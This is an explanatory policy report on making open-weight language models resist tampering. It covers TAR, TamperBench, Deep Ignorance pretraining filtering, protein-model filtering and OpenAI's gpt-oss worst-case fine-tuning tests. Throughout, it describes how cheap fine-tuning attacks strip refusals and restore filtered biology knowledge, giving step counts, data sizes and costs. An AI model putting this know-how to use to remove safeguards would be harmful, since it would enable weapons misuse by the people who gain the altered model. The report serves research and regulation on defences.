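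Even the wording around a question could change the result. TAR's first released biology model scored close to 25 per cent on WMDP in the standard format. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had either people or another AI model pick out its answers. The score rose above 45 per cent without any fine-tuning, so the standard test had missed much of the knowledge still in the model.

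They reached the same conclusion another way. If a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, training it on unrelated text should not restore that knowledge. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on text whose content the developers had meant the model to keep. RepNoise largely lost its protection after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Both methods seem to have made knowledge harder to reach, which protects less than removing it would.

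Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to the 2025 version. They confirmed that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples, and traced their earlier result to a fault in a software library. The library had used a default seed instead of the ones they chose, so their test attacks had presented examples in orders already used in TAR's training. They also found that their supposedly harmless training text contained a significant amount of the forbidden material, which had caused the weakness to a change of format. After cleaning the text and training new models, they no longer saw that weakness.

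Qi and colleagues, who ran most of their tests on the new biology model at the TAR team's request, agreed that it had fixed the formatting problem. But they found that it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. When tested on a wider range of tasks than the TAR team had used, it also performed noticeably worse, and it answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

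The TAR team maintained that resistance lasted for 500 steps against nearly all of its attacks, regardless of the order of examples, far beyond the 64 steps used in training. The new tests don't directly refute this narrower claim, since those attacks ran for 1,000 steps. The difference may not matter much in practice, because Qi and colleagues needed only four data-centre graphics processors for the longer attacks, and doubling the number of steps is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. Six attacks in the TAR team's own final tests also recovered most of the biology score.

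The two teams also disagreed about whether to judge a safeguard by its average or worst-case performance. The 2024 paper's main result was an average over 28 attacks, but 20 of those were variations on one method with the same data, and only two were of the most effective kind. Qi and colleagues argued that security depends on the worst case. They are right about weapons misuse, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. An average is more informative when ordinary users weaken a safeguard by accident.

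### TamperBench and the state of the field in 2026

Defences were hard to compare because each team tested its own in a different way. To solve this, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common set of attacks, defences and tests. They applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most about eight billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR.

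The researchers tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, ranging from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 sets of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test that scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer.

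The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, another test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, they could have counted attacks that left a model willing to answer any request but too damaged to help anyone. When they dropped the condition, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent.

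The most effective attack on each model raised its harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the highest score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much capability, which may be one reason why Casper and colleagues found no mention of such training in developers' technical reports.

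Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, including TAR, to three models with eight billion weights each. Four barely changed average harmfulness under deliberate attack on the two models for which they reported this comparison. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and the attacked models were still harmful. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

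Some of the defences had been tested against stronger attacks than their designers intended, so the researchers also tried a much weaker one, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. They adjusted two defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither defence brought any model's score below 0.82. Such training could help a company that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone who sets out to remove the safeguards.

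Larger models did no better in preliminary tests. Fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86. Both are much smaller than the largest open-weight models, but the results give no indication that size offers protection.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) named Triplet as a leading defence in the February version of their abstract. They have since removed Triplet from the abstract and now conclude that existing defences largely fail against a systematic search for effective attacks.

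TamperBench has a narrower scope than a weapons law would need. Its experiments cover safeguards that make a model refuse requests, but not those meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, such as pretraining data filtering. StrongREJECT also covers harmful requests in general, so a high score does not show that the model can provide useful information about biological weapons. The results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the altered models would be.

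*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of a safeguard because people who run a model themselves can also influence its behaviour without retraining it.

### How much resistance is enough

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that tamper resistance increases the initial effort needed to misuse a model but "can eventually be circumvented", and they recommend it only as a supplement to other protections. Casper and colleagues take the same view of safeguards in general.

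There is a limit to how much cost a safeguard can usefully impose. TAR's designers assumed that no attacker would spend a large share of what the original training had cost, because at that price the attacker could train a new model without safeguards. A defence that made removal almost that expensive would be about as good as a defence could be. Existing ones are nowhere near it. According to Casper and colleagues, as Hossain and colleagues report, developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. (Stephen Casper is also one of the researchers behind TamperBench.)

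How hard a safeguard is to remove could decide a case under a duty of reasonable care or under the EU Code's requirement that safeguards be "sufficiently robust". But none of the legal texts specifies how many steps, or how much money or skill, removal should take.

Researchers have not agreed on a measure that lawmakers could adopt, and the same model could pass one test and fail another. The TAR team averaged its results over many attacks, while Qi and colleagues recommended reporting the worst result over repeated attempts. TamperBench also reports the worst result, but only from a fixed number of attempts and only if the model keeps most of its ability. When its researchers accepted a 20 per cent loss of ability instead of 10, some models became considerably more harmful. TamperTest, a framework presented at ICLR in 2026, tracks a model throughout the attack and combines the results into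 a single number, the tamper resistance integral.

Qi and colleagues suggest a useful comparison with safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers nothing beyond that, and buyers know what it means. A similar rating for a model would have to specify the attacker's skill, data, computing power and number of attempts, and how much ability the altered model may lose before the attack no longer counts as successful. Regulators could then decide which rating a model needs, based on how dangerous it would be without its safeguards.

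Unlike a burglar who opens one safe, someone who removes a model's safeguards can post the altered copy for everyone else to download. A developer therefore has to judge resistance against the most skilled person who might remove the safeguards and share the result, rather than against a typical would-be attacker. That person may have no interest in weapons and simply dislike refusals.

A rating would also become outdated. Removing a safeguard currently requires some skill in setting up training, recognising why an attempt has failed and choosing better settings. Capable AI assistants can increasingly do this work, which would allow more people to remove safeguards. None of the experiments described here measured how much an assistant helps, but TamperBench already automated the search for effective settings. The EU Code's release test requires a developer to forecast whether the risk will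 remain acceptable, and improving assistants make that harder for a developer that relies on tamper resistance.

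## Removing dangerous knowledge from training data: the Deep Ignorance experiments

Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start, whereas TAR and similar defences are meant to make that knowledge hard to reach in a finished model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main public test of whether filtering protects an open-weight model. The paper, by researchers from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, appeared at ICLR in 2026. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and filtering did not measurably reduce their general ability. TAR's developers had claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, with a considerable loss of ability.

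But the computing for such an attack costs less than $200. How well filtering protects a published model therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to find suitable training text, and on whether a user could give the model the missing information directly.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place. A second round of fine-tuning can remove the wrapper with very few examples, since it only has to restore an existing ability. That would explain why 64 harmful examples were enough to defeat the refusals of a 70-billion-weight Llama model in the TamperBench tests. Methods that try to erase knowledge from a finished model have much the same weakness.

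If a model never saw the dangerous material in training, an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes a large amount of good text and someone who knows which text to use. However, a model that has learned ordinary biology already has much of the vocabulary and background, and no filter catches every relevant document. Filtering therefore makes the attacker's work harder, but only experiments can show by how much.

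The protection from filtering also applies only to knowledge. A model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another team, one trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies. Serious help with a biological weapon depends on precise facts, so filtering is better suited to preventing it than most other kinds of misuse.

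### The filter and the models

The full filter had two stages. The researchers had a Llama model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive biology to make a list of 6,178 terms. A word search then let through any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 per cent of the training text. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell sensitive biology from everything else. The classifier needs more computation than the word search, so using it on less than a tenth of the documents made the filtering more efficient.

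Building this filter and running both stages over all the text took about 2.6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83 per cent of the 3.1 × 10^22 needed to train one model. Running the filter took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. A developer could hardly argue that this was too expensive to be a reasonable precaution. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because a developer has to filter the data before pretraining begins. If it discovers just before release that its model is dangerous, it has to retrain from the start to benefit from filtering.

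The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.86 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens were web pages, and the last 50 billion had a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer exercises. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the "strong filter" model, the researchers removed every document that the word search caught. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same with the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion they kept the caught documents that the classifier classified as harmless.

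These models were unfinished. They had not been trained as chatbots, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the biology questions in WMDP, the proxy benchmark the TAR team used. It scored 53 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size.

### Scores before any attack

A model can score above chance on WMDP without knowing the biology it tests. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without being shown the question. The researchers removed those 405. They also made a second version of the test, which presents each of the four options separately and counts the one the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on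 both versions.

General ability in this table is an average over four standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Sensitive biology, options shown together | Sensitive biology, answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

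On the version with separate answers, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown together, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from spotting implausible options rather than knowing biology, but the test cannot separate the two. Deep Ignorance also tested whether the filtered models did worse only because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. Extra practice raised the scores of the weak-filter model and the unfiltered model by about two points each, so the gap remained.

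Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit-breaking, a defence that trains a finished model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal activity. It left out TAR, which needed a lot of computing power and had done badly in other researchers' tests. Before any fine-tuning, filtering and circuit-breaking were about equally good. Circuit-breaking did slightly better when the model saw all the answer options, and it coped better with prompts that included worked examples. Filtering did slightly better when the model didn't see the options, and it coped better with computer-generated adversarial prompts. If nobody could change the weights, a developer would have little reason to prefer filtering.

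### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks for more than ten times as long as the models with only post-training defences. The researchers attacked each model four times by fine-tuning it on 24,453 scientific papers closely related to the benchmark. Each attack used 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on sensitive biology did not change. People who adapt a filtered model for harmless work are therefore unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

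"Resistance" here is limited. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the same experiment less favorably in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They take it to show that up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning restore the performance that filtering removed. On that reading, it takes roughly 10,000 steps to undo the safeguard.

Counting steps also exaggerates how much larger this attack was than earlier ones. Each step processed 16 passages of text, so a full attack of about 10,000 steps processed about 160,000 passages. According to O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, the attacks by the TAR team and by Qi and colleagues used at most 500 and 1,000 steps, but with up to 128 and 64 passages per step. Each of those attacks could therefore have processed up to 64,000 passages. The new attack used ten to twenty times as many steps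 but processed only about two and a half times as many passages.

O'Brien and colleagues reported the average of their four runs. An average can hide a successful attack, as Qi and colleagues had shown with TAR. O'Brien and colleagues accept that tests like theirs can only set a lower limit on the worst case and that other attacks would probably do better.

### When someone supplies the missing information

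A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test how much this matters, the researchers had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of sensitive biology papers. They asked each question with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included. A search tool would have the same effect, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can connect it to one.

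Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model helped considerably. The combined model resisted answering even when a supplied passage contained the answer. It also did better than filtering alone against prompts with worked examples and attempts to manipulate its internal activity. But circuit-breaking is applied to a finished model and remains vulnerable to fine-tuning. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage, every defence failed. Filtering and circuit-breaking together may therefore stop a casual user of an open-weight model, but not someone with the skill to retrain it.

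O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for simple facts, but it is less convincing if the model's main contribution is to explain technical papers to someone who couldn't follow them, combine findings from several papers, or work out why an attempt failed. A multiple-choice question about one abstract does not measure that kind of help. Filtering will probably protect less as open-weight models get better at doing their own research with tools, because they will depend less on what they memorised in training.

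The same property can be an advantage for a closed model. The company could train the model without the sensitive material and then connect it to a database of sensitive papers for trusted scientists only. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot restrict what users connect to it.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false information. They had an AI model rewrite the sensitive papers with incorrect details and added the results to the last part of the training text. This slightly slowed some of the fine-tuning attacks, but it often raised the models' scores on sensitive biology, perhaps because the rewritten papers still made the models more familiar with the subject. The researchers found no compelling evidence that adding the false papers worked better than filtering alone.

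### Harmless text that the filter discards

The researchers chose to remove too many documents rather than too few. The strong filter removed 8.4 per cent of the web documents and 9.4 per cent of the documents in the final stage, far more than could plausibly help anyone make a weapon. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98 per cent of the sensitive documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were sensitive.

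The weak filter, which discarded about 5 per cent of the final-stage documents, also removed some unexpected ones. These included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. More often, it removed medical, public health and virology papers, which many people have good reasons to want in a model's training data.

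The finding that filtering did not reduce general ability therefore needs some qualification. The separate test of harmless biology covered high-school and college material but left out virology and medical genomics, because they overlapped too much with what the researchers were trying to remove. A vaccine researcher might notice a loss that the tests did not measure. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss, though they expect better filters to reduce the problem.

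*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that a developer who filters training data must either leave in some dangerous text or take out some useful text. It proposes a training method that confines dangerous knowledge to a specific part of the model's weights, which the developer can then delete. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed biology knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. A developer could publish the reduced model and keep the complete version for trusted users.

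Another approach is to remove words and phrases instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same reduction in medical ability, models trained this way lost less ability in biology than models trained with document filtering. The token-filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions without refusing unrelated ones. This counters a common worry that a model cannot learn to decline questions about a subject it has never seen.

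### What it costs to teach the missing material

A standard estimate for the computation needed to train a model is six operations for each weight and each token. For 6.86 billion weights and 305 million tokens, this gives:

6 × (6.86 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.26 × 10^19 operations

An accelerator, the type of chip developers use to train models, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, it would finish the job in about 31,400 seconds, or just under nine hours. Figures from the pretraining runs also give just under nine hours. Those runs used about 8.3 operations per weight per token, mainly because a memory-saving technique repeats some calculations, and each H100 performed 5.58 × 10^14 operations a second.

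The attack costs about $35 at $4 an hour for an H100, the rate that Maiwald and colleagues assume. They also calculate a slightly higher figure of $50 from the running time that O'Brien and colleagues reported, 17 hours on two H200 chips, assuming $5 an hour per chip. The $50 figure assumes that the 17 hours covered all four attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' wording is ambiguous, and if each attack took 17 hours, one would cost $170.

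Any of these sums is tiny compared with the cost of the original training, which used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack. An attacker could fail several times and start again without spending much. The attack used less than 0.1 per cent of the original computation. An early version of SB 1047 made someone else responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original computation, so the original developer would have remained responsible for this copy.

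Larger models cost more to fine-tune. Training a model with a hundred times as many weights, all used for every token, on the same 305 million tokens would cost about $3,500. The attacker would also need many chips at once and more skill to run them. These requirements might deter a curious amateur but would not stop a group with a modest budget.

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main difficulty to be obtaining suitable text for fine-tuning, rather than the computing. They write that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. In their experiments, the attacker already had a suitable collection of papers, which experts had helped to assemble for WMDP. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, several thousand times the price of the computing. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and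 get significant expert help.

This is a rough guide at best. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, and WMDP covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, so the biology text alone cost less. But the experts were assembling a fairly harmless proxy. Text that taught a model something truly dangerous would be harder to find or write, and fewer experts could judge whether it was correct. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort put into such a dataset and its effectiveness is not well understood.

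People who could assemble the text probably need the model's help least. This lowers the risk from any one of them, but a single expert could alter the model once and publish it for people without that knowledge. Filtering is a much better safeguard if few capable people would want to do that, but the experiments cannot show how many would.

Filtering also creates a new risk, because the developer has to identify dangerous documents to remove them, and a list or archive of what it removed would save an attacker much of the work of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out. A company planning to publish its weights would need to guard the removed documents, and any list of them, at least as carefully as it guards the weights before release.

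### Protein models, where the data is public

Specialised biology models show how much the data barrier matters. Protein language models learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as other language models learn from text. They help researchers design medicines, but they could also contribute to dangerous work. Developers usually publish the models' weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, filtering has been the preferred safeguard for biological models. The developers of the well-known models Evo 2 and ESM3, in its open version, left some or most of the data on viruses out of training.

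Maiwald and colleagues, some of them at AISI, trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights without data on viral proteins. Filtering out this data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at tasks involving other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing data almost entirely restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of at most $79 for the largest model.

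That is about what the computing cost in the Deep Ignorance attack. But here most of the relevant protein data is already public, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to assemble it. Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard for these models. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controls on access to the models or data may also be necessary. They add that their tests measure ability with viral proteins in general, not the ability to cause harm.

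### Evidence from other models and the question of scale

Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, published its own filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a wider target than biology alone. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text. Filtering reduced the score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which removed a third of the margin over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

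That is a smaller reduction than O'Brien and colleagues achieved. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment could not show much about models with real expertise. Chen and colleagues describe the models only as "medium" in size, which makes the result hard to compare with others. They also left resistance to fine-tuning, the most important question for open weights, to future research.

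Of the filters Deep Ignorance compared, one based on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising harmful documents in a test set that versions of the same model had written. But when the researchers added it as a second check on real training text, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. To show that its filter works, a developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered text and test that model, because results from sorting test documents aren't enough.

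Later experiments suggest that filtering removes more knowledge from larger models, at least before anyone attacks them. Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With word-level filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Maiwald and colleagues report that Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

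The evidence on fine-tuning is less encouraging. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. In their largest models, the version with word-level filtering needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the RMU version to match the unfiltered model. The version with document filtering, the kind that O'Brien and colleagues used, needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU version, well below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

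Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found even weaker resistance to fine-tuning. They filtered medical documents out of the training text for models with up to about one billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers. After fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, the largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many tokens. Their model was also originally trained on far more text, but relative to that training, they still used about a hundred times as much fine-tuning text as Glarou and Jaggi.

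Different measurements probably explain part of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, which it may do quickly, while answering specialist exam questions requires particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the biology in WMDP, and the filters differed. The 100,000-token result therefore shows that measured resistance depends heavily on the subject and the test, but it does not refute the 300 million figure. A regulator should not treat 300 million tokens as a property of filtering in general.

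Glarou and Jaggi then tried to strengthen filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. This advantage grew with model size, while the resistance from filtering alone stayed roughly the same or fell slightly. Even 2.1 million tokens is little fine-tuning for a model with a billion weights, so the method would need to become much stronger in large models for the computing required to be a serious barrier.

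The published experiments were far below frontier scale. Training each *Deep Ignorance* model took about one three-thousandth of the 10^26 operations that several of the American laws and bills use to define a frontier model. A larger model may lose more from filtering, as the smaller tests suggest. But it may also work out missing facts from related subjects, learn from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or make better use of whatever an attacker supplies. Frontier developers also train on images and many languages, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text.

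Some large developers already filter their training data, and OpenAI says it did so for gpt-oss. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that mention filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's filter kept any dangerous knowledge out of its model. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers, said that the companies have the resources for this kind of research but keep their pretraining secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks.

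## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model as an attacker would modify it

OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models and trained them to refuse dangerous requests, but did not claim either safeguard would last once the weights were public. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), published with the weights, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to cause harm directly.

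In arguing for release, OpenAI assumed that someone would modify the model so that it no longer refused harmful requests. It therefore built the most dangerous version it thought a capable attacker could make and tested it. If that version stayed below a danger threshold, it would matter little whether the safeguards held. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

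Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates are weak evidence of how a model could behave after strangers retrain it.

### The most dangerous version OpenAI could make

gpt-oss comes in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and OpenAI concentrated on the larger one. The threshold was the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's closed products were already near that line. Less than three weeks earlier, it had launched ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology.

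Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, because $1 million would buy about 12 per cent of the computing used to train the larger gpt-oss model (2.1 million hours of H100 time, or about $8.4 million at $4 an hour).

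The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best internal training methods to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. The biology version had extra training in using a web browser. OpenAI kept both versions private.

The biology version did better on tests of knowledge than on tests of finding mistakes in laboratory work:

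| Test | Expert score for comparison | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) and 80% (consensus answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

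OpenAI mainly compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below High. Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge and lower on their other biology tests. They used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss than the final release version used in the model card, where o3 scored higher on the multiple-choice test too. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

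But o3 was itself close to the threshold. According to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in protocols. The judgment that gpt-oss was safe to publish therefore depended heavily on its weakness at this task.

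SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it use a browser. Removing refusals is cheap, as the TamperBench results show, and gpt-oss could already use a browser when OpenAI released it. An attacker could therefore probably get much of the same improvement for far less than a million dollars.

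The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss already attempted the cyber tests without refusing, so there were no refusals to remove. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the altered version scored three percentage points below o3. In simulated networks, which require an attacker to link several steps, no model completed a scenario without help. The models mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

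### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed a draft of its method to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent.

METR made seventeen of the recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them, while METR counts eight. Some of the changes made the test considerably stronger. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also added training material on faulty protocols, where gpt-oss was weakest, and the model still fell short of the experts. But OpenAI acted on only two of METR's six requests for additional tests.

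METR's main remaining concern was the danger threshold. OpenAI told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them, explain the reasoning behind them or describe how it registered them. Although outsiders can see that the altered model generally scored below o3, they don't know what score would have stopped the release.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but its discussion of the thresholds had mentioned differences between the draft and published papers, and METR removed that reference at OpenAI's request.

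### Halving the biology data

For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filter for weapons-related text that it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. To test whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and compared the two. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse at biology than expected from its general ability, but it did not.

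Casper and colleagues cite this result as a case of ineffective filtering, and suggest that the success of filtering may depend on how developers do it. That is plausible, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Halving a dataset leaves the model plenty to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filters were meant to remove all the dangerous documents. Wallace and colleagues also mention only the halving as a difference between the two models' data, so we cannot tell from their comparison what the GPT-4o filter achieved.

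They suggest that the result may be partly reassuring, because an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. They did not test this, and elsewhere they list restoring the filtered documents among the steps that might raise the model's capabilities further. The omission is important because the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that such training needs little computing power once someone has the right text.

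### Whether a real attacker could do better

In August 2025, few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's training methods or its collection of specialist biology data. The researchers also tried several other ways to improve the model's performance. In biology, sampling repeated answers and taking the most common one did not help. In cybersecurity, none of the alternatives to their main method added more than four percentage points. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively before release, and it seems to have had little untapped ability left.

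The attack was weaker in other respects. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as small and incomplete, and their tools as basic. Other research teams had improved performance by dividing work among several AI agents, which OpenAI did not try.

METR noted that the test excluded people with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and that such people need not be malicious. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. This is a serious gap, because someone could misuse a model without paying for its most expensive training.

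Future attackers will also have better training methods and stronger models to generate training data. OpenAI's results show what its own methods could do in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI says its cyber scores are probably lower bounds.

A later attacker would also have newer open-weight models to choose from and would probably start with the strongest. The risk from gpt-oss itself may therefore shrink over time, but only because other developers have published more capable models.

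### A baseline that rises with each release

OpenAI assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss by comparing it with other open models, at first mainly DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than that model. While OpenAI was still testing, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art among open models. The new releases made the marginal risk of gpt-oss look smaller, although gpt-oss had not become any safer.

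Wallace and colleagues made a cautious comparison: they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already get from those rivals. Even so, gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, and they accept that its release may have added a little to what open models could do in biology.

There is a good case for considering marginal risk, since withholding a model achieves little if attackers can already download an equally useful one.

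This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose each one releases a model that scores three points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous knowledge, because three points seems too little to matter. After ten such releases, the best open model scores 30 points higher than at the start, which may be well past the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The EU Code's exemption from protecting weights also expands with each release.

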